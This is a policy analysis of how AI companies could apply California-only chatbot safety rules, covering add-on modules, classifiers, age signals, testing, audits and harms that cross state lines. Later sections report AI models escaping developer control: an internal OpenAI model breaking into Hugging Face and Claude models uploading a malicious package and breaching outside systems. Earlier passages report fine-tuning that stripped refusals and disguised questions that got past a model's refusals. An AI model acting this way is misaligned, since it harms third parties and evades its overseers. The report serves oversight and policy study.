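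The drawback of running a second copy of the model for one state's children is the extra hardware. At the common precision of two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes of memory, and the second copy would sit nearly idle during school hours and overnight. The company could instead use a smaller model that it already runs, but teenagers in California might then get worse help with algebra than teenagers in Nevada.

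Choosing the model adds almost no delay. Switching in the middle of a conversation adds more, because the new model has to process the conversation from the beginning. The user may also notice that her companion suddenly sounds different. Switching only when a classifier finds something worrying saves the company money, but the original model will still handle any dangerous conversation the classifier misses.

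A small add-on module is a cheaper way to get some of the same effect. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of numbers beside them. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input by a table of weights *W*, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables, so the layer uses

*W* + *BA*

where *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. *W* contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together contain about 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many. The server can keep one copy of *W* for everybody and add a California module only when a request needs it. The extra arithmetic is slight, though the server needs software that can handle requests with different modules together.

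An add-on can change the model's behaviour more deeply than a prompt can, and users can't remove its effect by arguing with the model. It carries the usual risks of training, including side effects on unrelated behaviour, but only for users who get the add-on. It is also trained for one version of the model, so the company must normally retrain it when the main model changes. Under SB 53, an add-on is more likely than a timer or a prompt to count as a modification of the model, because a California teenager's replies would depend on extra weights that aren't used for anyone in Ohio.

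### Rules that belong to a place

Most research on local safety rules concerns countries or languages rather than states. Zhao and colleagues built BabelSafe, a test based on 17 official sources on AI from 13 countries. A language model extracted the safety rules from each document in its original language. The researchers then generated about 51,000 requests and replies that broke or respected those rules, and reserved 20,000 for testing. Five models labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed.

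They then gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule along with each item. It caught 94 percent of the plainly worded requests that broke a rule, 72 percent of those disguised as professional or bureaucratic inquiries, and only 44 percent of the replies that broke one. BabelGuard-7B, a classifier the researchers trained for the task, caught 99, 97 and 49 percent, respectively. Both models very rarely flagged acceptable replies.

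Those results are worrying for California because many of the duties in Adam's Law concern what the chatbot says to the child rather than what the child asks. On BabelSafe's replies, even the best classifier missed half the violations. Some of these misses may be due to the test itself, which includes deliberately borderline replies. When people judged a sample of them, individual judgments matched the official label only 72.6 percent of the time.

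A classifier can also use a new rule to some extent without being trained on it. The researchers trained an early version of BabelGuard without a tenth of the rules. It caught 27 percent of the replies that broke those rules when relying on general knowledge, and 42 percent when it was given the rule. A company could therefore give users some protection on the day a new state law takes effect, and improve the classifier later.

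The English part of BabelSafe contains no state law, only two federal documents: a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The closest comparison is French, where France and Canada have separate rule sets. BabelGuard scored about equally well on both. But the test didn't include the same message under both sets of rules, so it doesn't show whether the verdict would change, which a company with a California policy needs to know.

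Training on local data greatly improved a safety classifier for Taiwan. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) collected 18,134 prompts from Taiwanese chatbot conversations and a popular online forum, and used most of them to train a LoRA add-on for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. On 665 test prompts, the original classifier caught 56.4 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of the safe ones. With the add-on, it caught 94.0 percent and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent. A version trained on only 1,078 examples caught 97.7 percent but wrongly flagged 1.7 percent.

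The test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, so the result probably overstates how well the add-on works. But the errors the add-on corrected make sense. About 69 percent of the unsafe prompts that Llama Guard missed used a local style of gossip that phrases insults as innocent questions. Others mixed Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien. A competing classifier instead flagged safe prompts, and 18 of its 21 false alarms involved ordinary political discussion.

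A California classifier would gain little of this kind, because Californians don't have a separate language for unsafe requests. A fourteen-year-old in Fresno and another in Reno may type the same sentence, in English or Spanish, and a classifier can't tell from the text that Adam's Law covers only the reply sent to Fresno. The company has to supply that information through the location lookup, so the classifier can't separate Californians from other users more accurately than the lookup does.

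Models that aren't told the user's location infer it from language. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects like legal protection against discrimination, without naming a country. They ran each prompt in English and Chinese with three kinds of system prompt, for a total of 2,520 responses. When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5 percent of the English responses assumed American rules and 53.3 percent of the Chinese responses assumed China's. All seven models showed this pattern.

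Without that pressure, the models were more cautious in English, where they often compared several countries or answered in general terms, than in Chinese. With no added system prompt, the American-made models based 42.9 percent of their Chinese responses on China's rules. A teenager in San Francisco who asks in Chinese how to report a violent parent could be sent to an office in the wrong country.

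The study counted any answer based on American rules as American, whether it followed federal or Texas law, so its results don't show how well models distinguish one state from another. A question written in English also doesn't indicate which state the user is in. A company that wants answers suited to California should name the state in the system prompt. That would probably help the Chinese speaker too, although none of the study's three system prompts named a place.

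### What stays in the weights

All of these controls except a separate model leave the original weights unchanged, so the model keeps whatever it learned in training. If a model can produce a recipe for a poison, a filter can stop the recipe from reaching someone in Fresno without removing the model's ability to produce it.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove most of its refusals. Its score on a test of general instruction-following barely moved, from 9.03 to 8.98 out of 10, but the share of its answers that were helpful and broke the safety config rose from 0.8 to 24.1 percent. The model's earlier training had taught it to decline those requests without erasing the knowledge needed to answer them. A system prompt or a filter affects that knowledge even less.

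Attackers can reach some of that knowledge even when they have to disguise their questions. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. Guessing on a four-choice test would get about 25 percent, so the model kept much of its ability under the first disguise.

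A California-only prompt also leaves the model's trained tendencies in place. If training has made a model tend to agree with people and encourage them to stay, the prompt has to counteract that tendency in every reply, even late in a long conversation. If the location lookup fails or an engineer switches off the wrong filter, users in California get the ordinary model. Removing a tendency altogether takes further training, which changes the model for users in every state.

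Training the model to behave differently when its system prompt mentions California would still adjust the same weights that produce replies for people in Ohio, and the developer can't know in advance that their replies will stay the same. CoSA's training, for example, lowered the Llama model's average on general ability tests from 75.2 to 74.3, a small loss that would affect everyone who used the model.

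Such a model may also react to the wrong cue. A student in Ohio who asks for help with an essay on the California gold rush might get the cautious version, while a teenager in Fresno might avoid it by claiming to be in Reno. A better plan is to train the model once to follow whatever safety instructions the company puts in its system prompt, as CoSA does. This still changes the global model, but the company doesn't have to retrain the model each time a state passes a law.

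### 156 versions to test

Twelve states have passed companion chatbot laws, so a company that follows each of them separately needs 13 sets of rules, including one for everywhere else. If it also divides users into four age brackets (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 and 17, and adults) and offers three products, such as a chat app, a voice assistant and a companion app, there are 156 combinations of rules, age bracket and product.

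13 rule sets × 4 age brackets × 3 products = 156 combinations

A company with special rules only for California would have 2 × 4 × 3, or 24. Testing everything in both English and Spanish would double either number.

Even one broad aim, such as protecting teenagers, can require different settings in each product, so testing one product doesn't show how another behaves. OpenAI's list of teen protections includes a search filter in its Atlas browser that hides explicit links by default. In Sora, its video app, the company keeps infinite scrolling off by default and doesn't recommend teenagers' accounts to adults.

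Any update to the model can break any of these combinations, even if the rules haven't changed. The new model may respond to the same instruction a little differently, or give more affectionate replies in long conversations. A linear probe depends on the internal numbers of one model, so the company has to train another for the new model and check the blocking thresholds again.

The rarer the failure a company wants to detect, the more tests it must run. If a configuration passes all of *n* independent tests, the company can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show with that confidence that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 breaks a rule, each configuration must pass about 3,000 tests without a failure.

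156 × 3,000 = 468,000 test conversations for each update

Computers can do most of this work. At a hypothetical price of two cents to generate and grade each conversation, the total would be $9,360, a small expense for a large company. Staff time is a bigger burden. If the automatic grader were unsure about 1 percent of the conversations, and a person needed three minutes to review each one, the review would take 234 hours. A company that updates its model every month would need more than one full-time reviewer, which might be difficult for a small start-up.

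If each of the 156 combinations has an independent 1 percent risk of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm per update is 1 − 0.99^156, or about 79 percent. Engineers who see false alarms with most updates may start to ignore the alarms.

The company can reduce the work by testing 52 well-chosen combinations that cover every pairing of state and age, state and product, and age and product. This would miss a fault that appears only for a specific combination of all three, such as 13-to-15-year-olds in Washington who use the voice assistant. The company could also build the rule sets from shared parts, with one break reminder and one romance filter for all the states that require them, so engineers don't have to maintain a dozen slightly different versions of each.

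### Leaks between configurations

Even if each configuration works on its own, information can pass from one to another, most obviously through memory. Many chatbots store past conversations and short notes about the user. Suppose a chatbot notes that a girl in Reno likes it to call her sweetheart. When she visits Sacramento, the company may block access to her old conversations but overlook the note, and the chatbot may still call her that. The company has to label each note with the rules in force when the chatbot wrote it, and check the label before the chatbot uses the note.

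A conversation already in progress has the same problem. If the girl started it in Reno, the California prompt takes effect when she crosses the border, but an hour of affectionate replies remains in the model's context, and it may continue in the same style. Starting a new conversation at the border would prevent that but would annoy her.

Some **caches** store complete answers to common questions so the server doesn't have to generate them again. If the server looks up these answers by the question's wording alone, a teenager in California may get an answer written for an adult in Ohio, and that answer may skip the California filter. The server should look up saved answers by configuration as well as wording.

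Another kind of cache stores the model's partial computation for text that opens many conversations. A different system prompt normally produces a separate entry, which makes mix-ups less likely but saves the company less money. The company can keep more of the savings by putting the shared instructions first and the California paragraph after them. With add-on modules, the server must also record which module produced each entry, because the same text gives different internal numbers with a different module.

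Agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software and sometimes other models, can lose track of the user's location. A teenager in Fresno might ask an agent to help her find new friends online. The agent hands part of the job to a second agent in a Virginia data centre, which uses the request's network address to determine location and wrongly places the user in Virginia. The second agent then applies the ordinary rules and sends its results back to Fresno. To prevent this, the first agent has to pass along a label with the rules that apply, and every service it calls has to follow that label. The company should also run the final result through the California output filter, since some of those services may belong to other firms.

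An agent may start a long task while the user is in Reno and deliver the result after she has reached Sacramento, so the server has to check her location again before it sends anything.

If a teenager in Fresno, California, and another in Reno, Nevada, are in the same group chat with a chatbot, both see the same reply. The company can either have the chatbot write two versions of each reply, which would leave the teenagers responding to different messages, or apply California's rules to everyone in the group.

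## Controlling access and monitoring use by place

A company can also restrict who may use a chatbot without changing its answers. For example, it can block a fourteen-year-old in Fresno from opening the chatbot, or one of its features, instead of instructing the chatbot not to flirt with her. An access rule doesn't depend on a filter judging every reply correctly, so it is less likely to fail late in a long conversation. But it also blocks harmless uses, so she may lose help with algebra too.

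### Ways to restrict access

Age assurance sorts users by age, so a company can exclude children or give them a restricted version. An identity check establishes who someone is, usually from an official document. According to Ansari, Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to collect identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances.

Access tiers give some customers more access than others. In May 2026, OpenAI had one free tier and five paid tiers for developers, who qualified for each paid tier by spending a set amount, from $5 to $1,000. Spending is weak evidence that a customer is trustworthy, so a tier for trusted users needs stronger evidence, such as an employer's confirmation that a person's job is testing a bank's computer security.

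A feature switch turns off one function, such as voice chat, and leaves the rest of the product available, while full withdrawal blocks the whole product. A company can limit either control to users it judges to be in California, though someone it wrongly places there could lose a feature.

AI companies already sell regional settings to businesses, but most aren't designed to apply local safety rules. Anthropic, for example, lets customers choose whether the model processes their requests only in the United States or anywhere in the world. California's chatbot laws depend on where the user is, not where the model runs, so a company couldn't avoid them by processing a Fresno teenager's messages in Oregon.

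### How the age signal works

California's Digital Age Assurance Act gives part of the job of age assurance to the companies that make operating systems, such as Apple and Google. Newsom signed the original act, AB 1043, in October 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A second law, AB 1856, amended it in September 2026. Under the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), the process works like this:

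1. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of the device's main user. The person answering must be an adult or the child's parent or guardian.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 and 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and launches an app, the developer must request the age signal from the operating system or the app store.
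4. The developer receives the bracket, without the user's name or birth date.
5. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal.

The act doesn't require anyone to check the answer given at setup. A fourteen-year-old who sets up her own laptop can pretend to be her mother. If the developer and the operating system company have made a good-faith effort to comply, neither is liable for a wrong signal. The signal also describes only the device's main user, so a ten-year-old who borrows his father's tablet will look like an adult, and the act imposes no liability for that either.

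A developer can't rely on the signal if it has clear and convincing information of its own that the age is wrong. If a father sets up a linked account and tells the developer that his daughter is 13, the developer must treat her as 13 even if her phone signals that she is an adult.

Some devices won't send an age signal at first, because operating system companies have until July 1, 2027, to ask for the ages of people who use devices set up before January. Others may never send one, because the act exempts operating systems that anyone may copy, modify and redistribute, which includes most versions of Linux. The age requirement in Adam's Law starts on January 1, so for these users a chatbot company will need another way to determine age, or will have to give everyone the children's protections.

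Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the act, which are up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 per affected child for an intentional one.

### The gap for browser users

Someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser may not send an age signal. An earlier version of AB 1856 would have required browsers and websites to use the signal too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill until legislators removed that language. Alajaji (2026) wrote in a July letter, *A.B. 1856*, that the change had prevented a "massive expansion" of the underlying law's privacy and security risks.

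If a girl has installed the chatbot's app and later logs in to the same account on the company's website, the company must still apply what it learned from her phone. This narrows the gap, but it remains for people who have only used the website or who use it without an account.

For these users, Adam's Law borrows a standard from SB 976, California's 2024 social media law, which requires a company to reasonably determine that a user is not a minor. The Attorney General has proposed rules on what counts as reasonable. Under the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act Regulations*, a company couldn't rely on the user's own statement, a minimum age in its terms of service, or a payment method that children can also use. The department's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that minors can easily claim to be adults and face few meaningful checks.

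Acceptable methods of checking age include facial analysis, evidence from a user's behaviour, official identification, and cryptographic proof that reveals only whether someone is a minor. The company can't require official identification. If a check is inconclusive, the company can't treat the user as an adult, and it must offer an appeal.

The proposed rules reject an age that a user types into a website but accept a phone's age signal, even though that signal depends on an age somebody typed in during setup. The phone's signal is probably more reliable, since a parent often sets up a young child's device without a particular app in mind, but it is still based on a declared age. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) told the department that declared ages can be useful as one layer among several.

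Companies would also have to publish figures on how well their methods work. The proposed rules set no fixed limit on errors, but they give the example of a method that mistakes at most 2 percent of children aged 14 and 15 for adults, 8 percent of those aged 16, and 15 percent of those aged 17. At those maximum rates, the method would mistake 23,000 children for adults in a group of 100,000 sixteen-year-olds and 100,000 seventeen-year-olds.

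A company would have to consider both how users might hide that they are in California and any location data it already collects for other purposes. For example, if it used network addresses to sell local advertising in San Diego, it couldn't ignore those addresses when deciding who gets California's protections.

These rules were not final in late November 2026. The California Department of Justice's status page, *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026), showed that staff were still reviewing public comments. The state's Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to review the rules, so a full review that began at the end of November would run into January. If the department changes the text, it must also allow at least 15 more days for comment, according to its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). SB 976 requires the Attorney General to adopt the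 rules by January 1, which now looks hard to meet. If the rules are late, chatbot companies will have to decide for themselves what is reasonable.

The notice estimates that age assurance will cost the operators with the most users an average of $82,707 in the first year, which seems low for a service with tens of millions of users. Industry groups worry more about privacy. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned that age checks encourage people to hand over identification or biometric data, which increases the risk of identity theft. Kelley Drye cites a data breach at the chat service Discord as a recent example.

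### Monitoring only California

If a company limits detailed monitoring of its chatbot to California, each log entry might contain the time, the account, the user's estimated state and age bracket, the rules applied, the filters' scores and any crisis referral. The entry doesn't need to include the whole conversation.

SB 243's first annual reports are due in 2027 and cover 2026, so companies needed to count crisis referrals from the start of 2026. The law requires a count of referrals rather than people, so a user who sees the hotline message six times in one night adds six to the total. A company should therefore also count the users involved, and state whether its figures cover California or the whole country.

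Software can flag worrying conversations, but people usually need to review the serious ones. Under Adam's Law, if the company decides that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, when that is safe for the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If children in California had two million conversations a week and software flagged one in 1,000, staff would have 2,000 to review. At six minutes each, that is 200 hours a week, or about five full-time jobs, and someone has to be available overnight.

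Monitoring conflicts with the aim of collecting less data. Ansari found that OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google's standard period was 90 days. Those periods are too short for an annual count, but a company can keep a running total without names and delete the logs used to compute it.

Conversations about self-harm are harder to delete early, because the three-year retention rule in Adam's Law also applies once a company has warned a parent about an imminent threat. According to GovBuddy's text of the law, the company can't delete the child's account during that time either. A child who recovers and wants to erase everything she told the chatbot would have to wait until that period ends.

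Age checks raise the opposite problem. The Attorney General's proposed rules require a company to delete the data from a check as soon as it no longer needs the data to comply, but an auditor might later want proof that the check took place. The company could delete the photograph of a user's face and keep only the result, the method and the date. That is probably a sensible compromise, but the proposed rules don't address it directly.

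Limiting detailed logs to California protects the privacy of people elsewhere, but the company still has to estimate everyone's location to decide whose activity to log.

### How little one state's traffic shows

A company that watches only its Californian users will learn about problems with a shared model slowly. Suppose a flaw leads a chatbot to give dangerous advice about fasting ten times a month across the United States, and 12 percent of its American conversations take place in California. If the cases occur at random and monitoring catches every one it covers:

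- nationwide monitoring finds ten cases a month, or one every three days;
- California-only monitoring finds an average of 1.2 cases a month, or one every 25 days.

If each of a month's ten cases has a 12 percent chance of occurring in California, the probability that none occurs there is 0.88^10, or about 28 percent. If staff need to see three similar cases to recognise a pattern, they have only an 11 percent chance of getting three from California in a given month. California's share of cases is even smaller for a chatbot with many users abroad.

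The California cases may also be unrepresentative because the extra safeguards affect them. If the California system prompt prevents most bad advice, staff might wrongly conclude that the model is safe without it. Monitoring one state can also miss coordinated misuse. Someone who spreads a suspicious project across 20 accounts might have only two in California, and each could look harmless.

Ansari describes a similar problem between countries. Governments can see cross-border use of a model if they cooperate, but not alone. Ansari also compares AI monitoring to drug side-effect reporting, where regulators have to find a few severe reactions among many minor ones. Pooling reports from many places makes that easier.

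A company can avoid most of these problems by monitoring users everywhere but applying the safeguards only in California. But it will then collect more data about people elsewhere, and learn of harm to children it has chosen not to give the same protection.

### What already exists, and against whom it works

Ansari's September 2026 survey covers twenty mechanisms, of which six are for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari used research papers and documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to rate how ready each one was, and chose the more cautious rating when the evidence was unclear.

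Fifteen had a technical basis in commercial production, two needed roughly two or three more years of work, two needed longer research, and one, which would measure the energy used by each request, was speculative. Output filters count among the fifteen because companies sell them, regardless of how many bad replies they miss.

Ansari then considered who might try to defeat each mechanism. The table shows how many of the twenty were rated adequate against a user and against the company running the model.

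| Who is trying to defeat it | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Company running the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The high-capability column represents opponents with the resources of a national government, so it matters little for a companion app. The drop from nine to two in the second row matters more, because it means a regulator has few tools that work against a moderately capable company that only wants to appear compliant, even though a company that wants to comply has plenty to use on its customers. Retraining a model can also weaken safeguards that depend on its trained behaviour, though controls that a hosting company runs separately can survive.

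The figures depend heavily on one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. Agreement on a standard measure, where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Nobody else rated the numbers in the table. Ansari also searched the companies' documents for key terms rather than reading them in full, and Amazon's evidence came from a single guide of about 4,800 pages. The documents date from May 2026, and the ratings don't cover models that people run on their own computers.

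### Checking that the promised settings ran

Suppose a company promises that every child in California gets its romance filter, and in June a regulator wants to know whether that was true in March. One option is to have testers set up test accounts on a phone in Fresno and another in Reno, both with the age signal for 13 to 15, and send the same messages from each. They could check whether the Fresno chatbot avoids telling the user it loves them, ends the session after an hour and retains nothing from the previous day's conversation. If 300 varied attempts to start a romance all failed, the testers could be 95 percent confident that such attempts succeed less than about 1 percent of the time.

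Testers don't need the company's cooperation for this, but the company might recognise them from their new accounts and repetitive messages and give them better protection than real children get. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly cut their emissions when their software detected an emissions test. Tests also can't show what happened before they were run.

The regulator needs retained logs to check how a company handled past requests. An auditor can take a random sample of requests from March and check which rules the company applied and whether each filter ran. The auditor can also compare the safety log with the usage records that companies keep for billing, which Ansari found at all four vendors. If the usage records show 40 million requests in a day and the safety log shows 37 million, the company has to account for the other three million.

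This comparison works only if the company keeps a short entry for every request, including those it judges to come from outside California. If it logs only the users it judges to be in the state, an auditor can't find the Californians it missed.

The auditor should also test the software that looks up each user's rules. They can feed it invented users, such as a thirteen-year-old whose location is unknown, or two seventeen-year-olds, one with a 9 percent chance of being in California and the other with an 11 percent chance. If the company's threshold is 10 percent, only the second seventeen-year-old should get the California rules. The software's change history shows who altered the rules and when.

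These checks catch different faults. Suppose an engineer accidentally switched off the romance filter for three days in March. The lookup would still have returned the right rules, and the tests in June would find nothing wrong. A log that recorded only which rules were returned would show no fault either. The auditor would notice the fault only if the log also recorded the filter's score for each reply, because those three days would have no scores.

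Adam's Law will eventually give outsiders some of this access through independent audits. The Attorney General can obtain a full audit report for cause but must keep it confidential, so parents and researchers will have to rely on the short public summary.

The company also controls its logs and change histories and could alter them. Ansari examined stronger forms of proof, including secure hardware that can issue a cryptographic certificate showing which software it ran. None of the four vendors offered this for requests to their models, and Ansari estimated that introducing it would take two or three years. A certificate for each reply would take longer. The proof would also cover only the software. If the company had wrongly recorded a girl in Fresno as being in Reno, the certificate would correctly show that it had applied the Nevada rules but would not reveal the location error.

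## Harms that do not stay where the user is

Even if a company can prove its safeguards ran for every user in California, someone in Nevada can still use the same model to hurt a Californian. The protection a California-only configuration provides therefore depends on where the harm occurs, which may be far from the user.

Policy writers often sort AI harms by type. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists six kinds, including security threats, privacy harms and psychological harms. It uses the "where" of a law to mean the company or other actor the law targets, not a place. A company deciding whether to limit a safeguard to one state needs to sort harms by who gets hurt instead. The division below is an analytical aid and has no legal status.

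| Who gets hurt | Example | Whom a safeguard on California users protects |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A chatbot encourages a child to harm herself | Users whom the company correctly places in California |
| An identifiable third person | Someone makes a sexual image of a classmate without her consent | People anywhere, but only from users in California |
| Anyone, anywhere | Someone uses a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Everyone slightly, and Californians no more than anyone else |

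If a chatbot encourages a fourteen-year-old in Fresno to harm herself, she is both the user and the victim, so a safeguard for users in California protects her. But she loses that protection when she visits her father in Reno, where she is in just as much danger.

When someone makes a sexual image of a real person, as users of xAI's Grok chatbot did in early 2026, the victim may never have used the product. How well a California-only safeguard protects her depends on where the people making the images are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the safeguard stops 90 percent of attempts by users in California. A girl in Fresno is probably most at risk from boys at her own school. If 80 percent of attempts to make images of girls like her come from within the state, the safeguard stops 72 percent of them (0.80 × 0.90). For an actress in Los Angeles, the attempts may come from strangers all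 over the country. If only 12 percent come from California, the safeguard stops about 11 percent.

A chatbot can also hurt a third party even when the user means no harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. A filter on Californian accounts would have kept the false story from users in California, but the mayor's constituents could still have seen it.

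The victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon can be anywhere, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk allows for this. Sometimes the harm reaches victims nobody chose. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry that it mistook for part of a simulation. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that the model hadn't targeted.

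Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote in their op-ed *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines." DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes another line from the op-ed: "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough."

### A simple model of misuse

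Some arithmetic makes the point clearer. The model below is an illustration, not an estimate from any study. It counts only attempts at misuse within the United States that would succeed without a safeguard, and it assumes that:

- attempts are spread across the country like the population, so 12 percent come from California;
- the safeguard stops 90 percent of the attempts it covers;
- every successful attempt does the same amount of harm;
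- people whom the safeguard stops don't try again.

Let *s* be the share of attempts from California, *h* the share of those that appear to come from elsewhere, and *e* the share of covered attempts that the safeguard stops. Successful attempts then fall by

*s* × (1 − *h*) × *e*

| Who gets the safeguard | Calculation | Fall in successes | Successes left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California users, all correctly located | 0.12 × 1 × 0.90 | 10.8% | 892 |
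| California users, half of whom appear to be elsewhere | 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.90 | 5.4% | 946 |
| Everyone, before evasion | 1 × 0.90 | 90% | 100 |

Even a perfect filter in California could reduce the total by only 12 percent, less than a poor filter that stopped 15 percent of attempts everywhere. The gap widens if attempts come from all over the world, because California has about 0.5 percent of the world's population. The local safeguard would then reduce successes by about 0.45 percent.

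Assuming that people give up after one refusal makes both approaches look more effective than they are. Someone who makes ten independent attempts against a filter that stops 90 percent of them has a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once. A local filter is weaker still, because that person may only need to appear to be in Nevada to avoid it.

Attempts also differ in how much harm they would do, and the most capable attackers are probably the most likely to hide their location. Suppose skilled attackers would cause 90 percent of the harm, and all those in California hide their location. The local safeguard then affects only the careless users who would cause the other 10 percent. It reduces total harm by 0.12 × 0.10 × 0.90, or about 1 percent.

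The model also leaves out other companies' products. If one company blocks an attacker everywhere, the attacker can try a competitor's AI model or download one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as good at hacking as OpenAI's. If that is right, one company's global safeguard would prevent much less than 90 percent of attacks, though still more than the same safeguard in one state.

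The model also leaves out the harm of refusing harmless requests, such as a technician's question about how to test a hospital's own network. A global filter would wrongly refuse more people than a local one because it covers more people. But when the victims could be anywhere, average users in Reno and Fresno pose about the same risk, and a wrongful refusal harms them about equally. A filter worth running in Fresno is therefore worth running in Reno, unless the law gives the company a reason to treat them differently. This reasoning doesn't apply to a one-hour limit on a child's chats, because families or states may reasonably disagree about whether the benefit is worth the nuisance.

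### Risks with no user to locate

A California-only configuration starts by checking the user's location, but some of the most serious risks don't involve a user, so there is no location to check.

**Theft of weights** takes the model away from the servers that run the company's filters and location checks. As with downloaded weights, only the trained-in safeguards remain, and the thief can try to remove those with further training. Unauthorized access to a model on the company's servers is a lesser problem because the company can close an account or cut off a vendor, which it can't do with a stolen copy. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reported that Anthropic was investigating whether a group had reached its restricted Mythos model through an outside vendor, days after a limited release.

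**Dangerous internal use** happens before a model has customers, and sometimes when the company never plans to release it. According to OpenAI, a research model intended only for internal use was mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Blocking every user in California, or in the world, would not have prevented the attack.

**Escape from the developer's control** can result from internal use, as it did in that case. An internal team noticed some unauthorised internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't realise how significant this was. OpenAI discovered the full activity after an alert on July 19, by which time the models had broken into Hugging Face.

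The filters might have worked if they had been in use. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states in a heading that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. Anthropic similarly concluded that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked its own models' actions in three incidents, when they broke into the systems of three organisations. Both companies were judging their own products after the fact, but if they are right, extending those safeguards to internal work would have helped far more than refining them for customers in one state.

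Companies can't leave every filter on during tests. Anthropic says it runs such evaluations without the usual safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do, so safety during these tests depends on containing the model. In Anthropic's case, the models' prompt stated that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The company thinks it could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time.

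SB 53 covers these risks more directly than the chatbot laws do. The statute's text, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the state's form for reporting critical safety incidents to include whether the incident was associated with internal use, but doesn't require it to include where any user was.

### The case for local safeguards anyway

A safeguard that people can evade may still stop those who don't care enough to try. Some viewers of restricted pornography sites, for example, gave up or went elsewhere rather than mask their location. This friction probably matters most for sexual images. A bored sixteen-year-old may act on impulse and drop the idea after one refusal, while hardly anyone plans a mass killing on impulse. Cyberattacks fall in between, since some attackers have little skill or patience.

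The friction that puts off some users is a good reason to have the safeguard in California even if others get around it. But it would put off a sixteen-year-old in Reno just as well, so it gives the company no reason to limit the safeguard to California. A global safeguard would also create more friction for Californians, because changing their apparent location would no longer help them avoid it.

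A better argument for starting locally is that a trial can produce evidence for wider use. Ziosi and colleagues think California's experience with SB 53 can supply real-world evidence for federal policy. The idea could extend to filters that work in only one state, though they don't have those in mind. A company that had never run a new cyber filter on real traffic might reasonably start with 12 percent of its American users and look for mistakes before covering the rest.

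Such a trial could measure how often the filter refuses harmless requests, how much it slows replies and how many people change their apparent location to avoid it, but not whether it prevents disasters. Suppose that, without the filter, people would use the model to cause one disaster every ten years, and 12 percent of those people were in California. Californians would then cause one disaster every 83 years on average, so a two-year trial would almost certainly record none, whether or not the filter worked. Expert testers who try to break the filter can produce better evidence in a few weeks, and they can do it anywhere.

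A random sample of users from every state would also be a better guide to wrongful refusals than Californians alone, who may ask different questions. The local trial's main advantage is that it measures evasion at a border. Before the trial starts, the company should decide how long it will last and which results would lead it to extend the filter to everyone. Otherwise the company could keep using the trial as a reason to leave other states uncovered.

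Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at Texas Law, argues in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that a state has no authority to include people outside its borders in its policy experiments, even for their own good. He criticises the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act for promising to "keep everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe", because most of those people can't vote in New York. He thinks private companies may be better places to experiment, partly because they can test rules at scale and adapt quickly.

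Frazier's argument could support the view that a state may require local safeguards but nothing broader. He also points out that developers can't train a separate frontier model for each state. But they can apply different filters in each state, so a rule about filters for users in California would avoid some of his objection.

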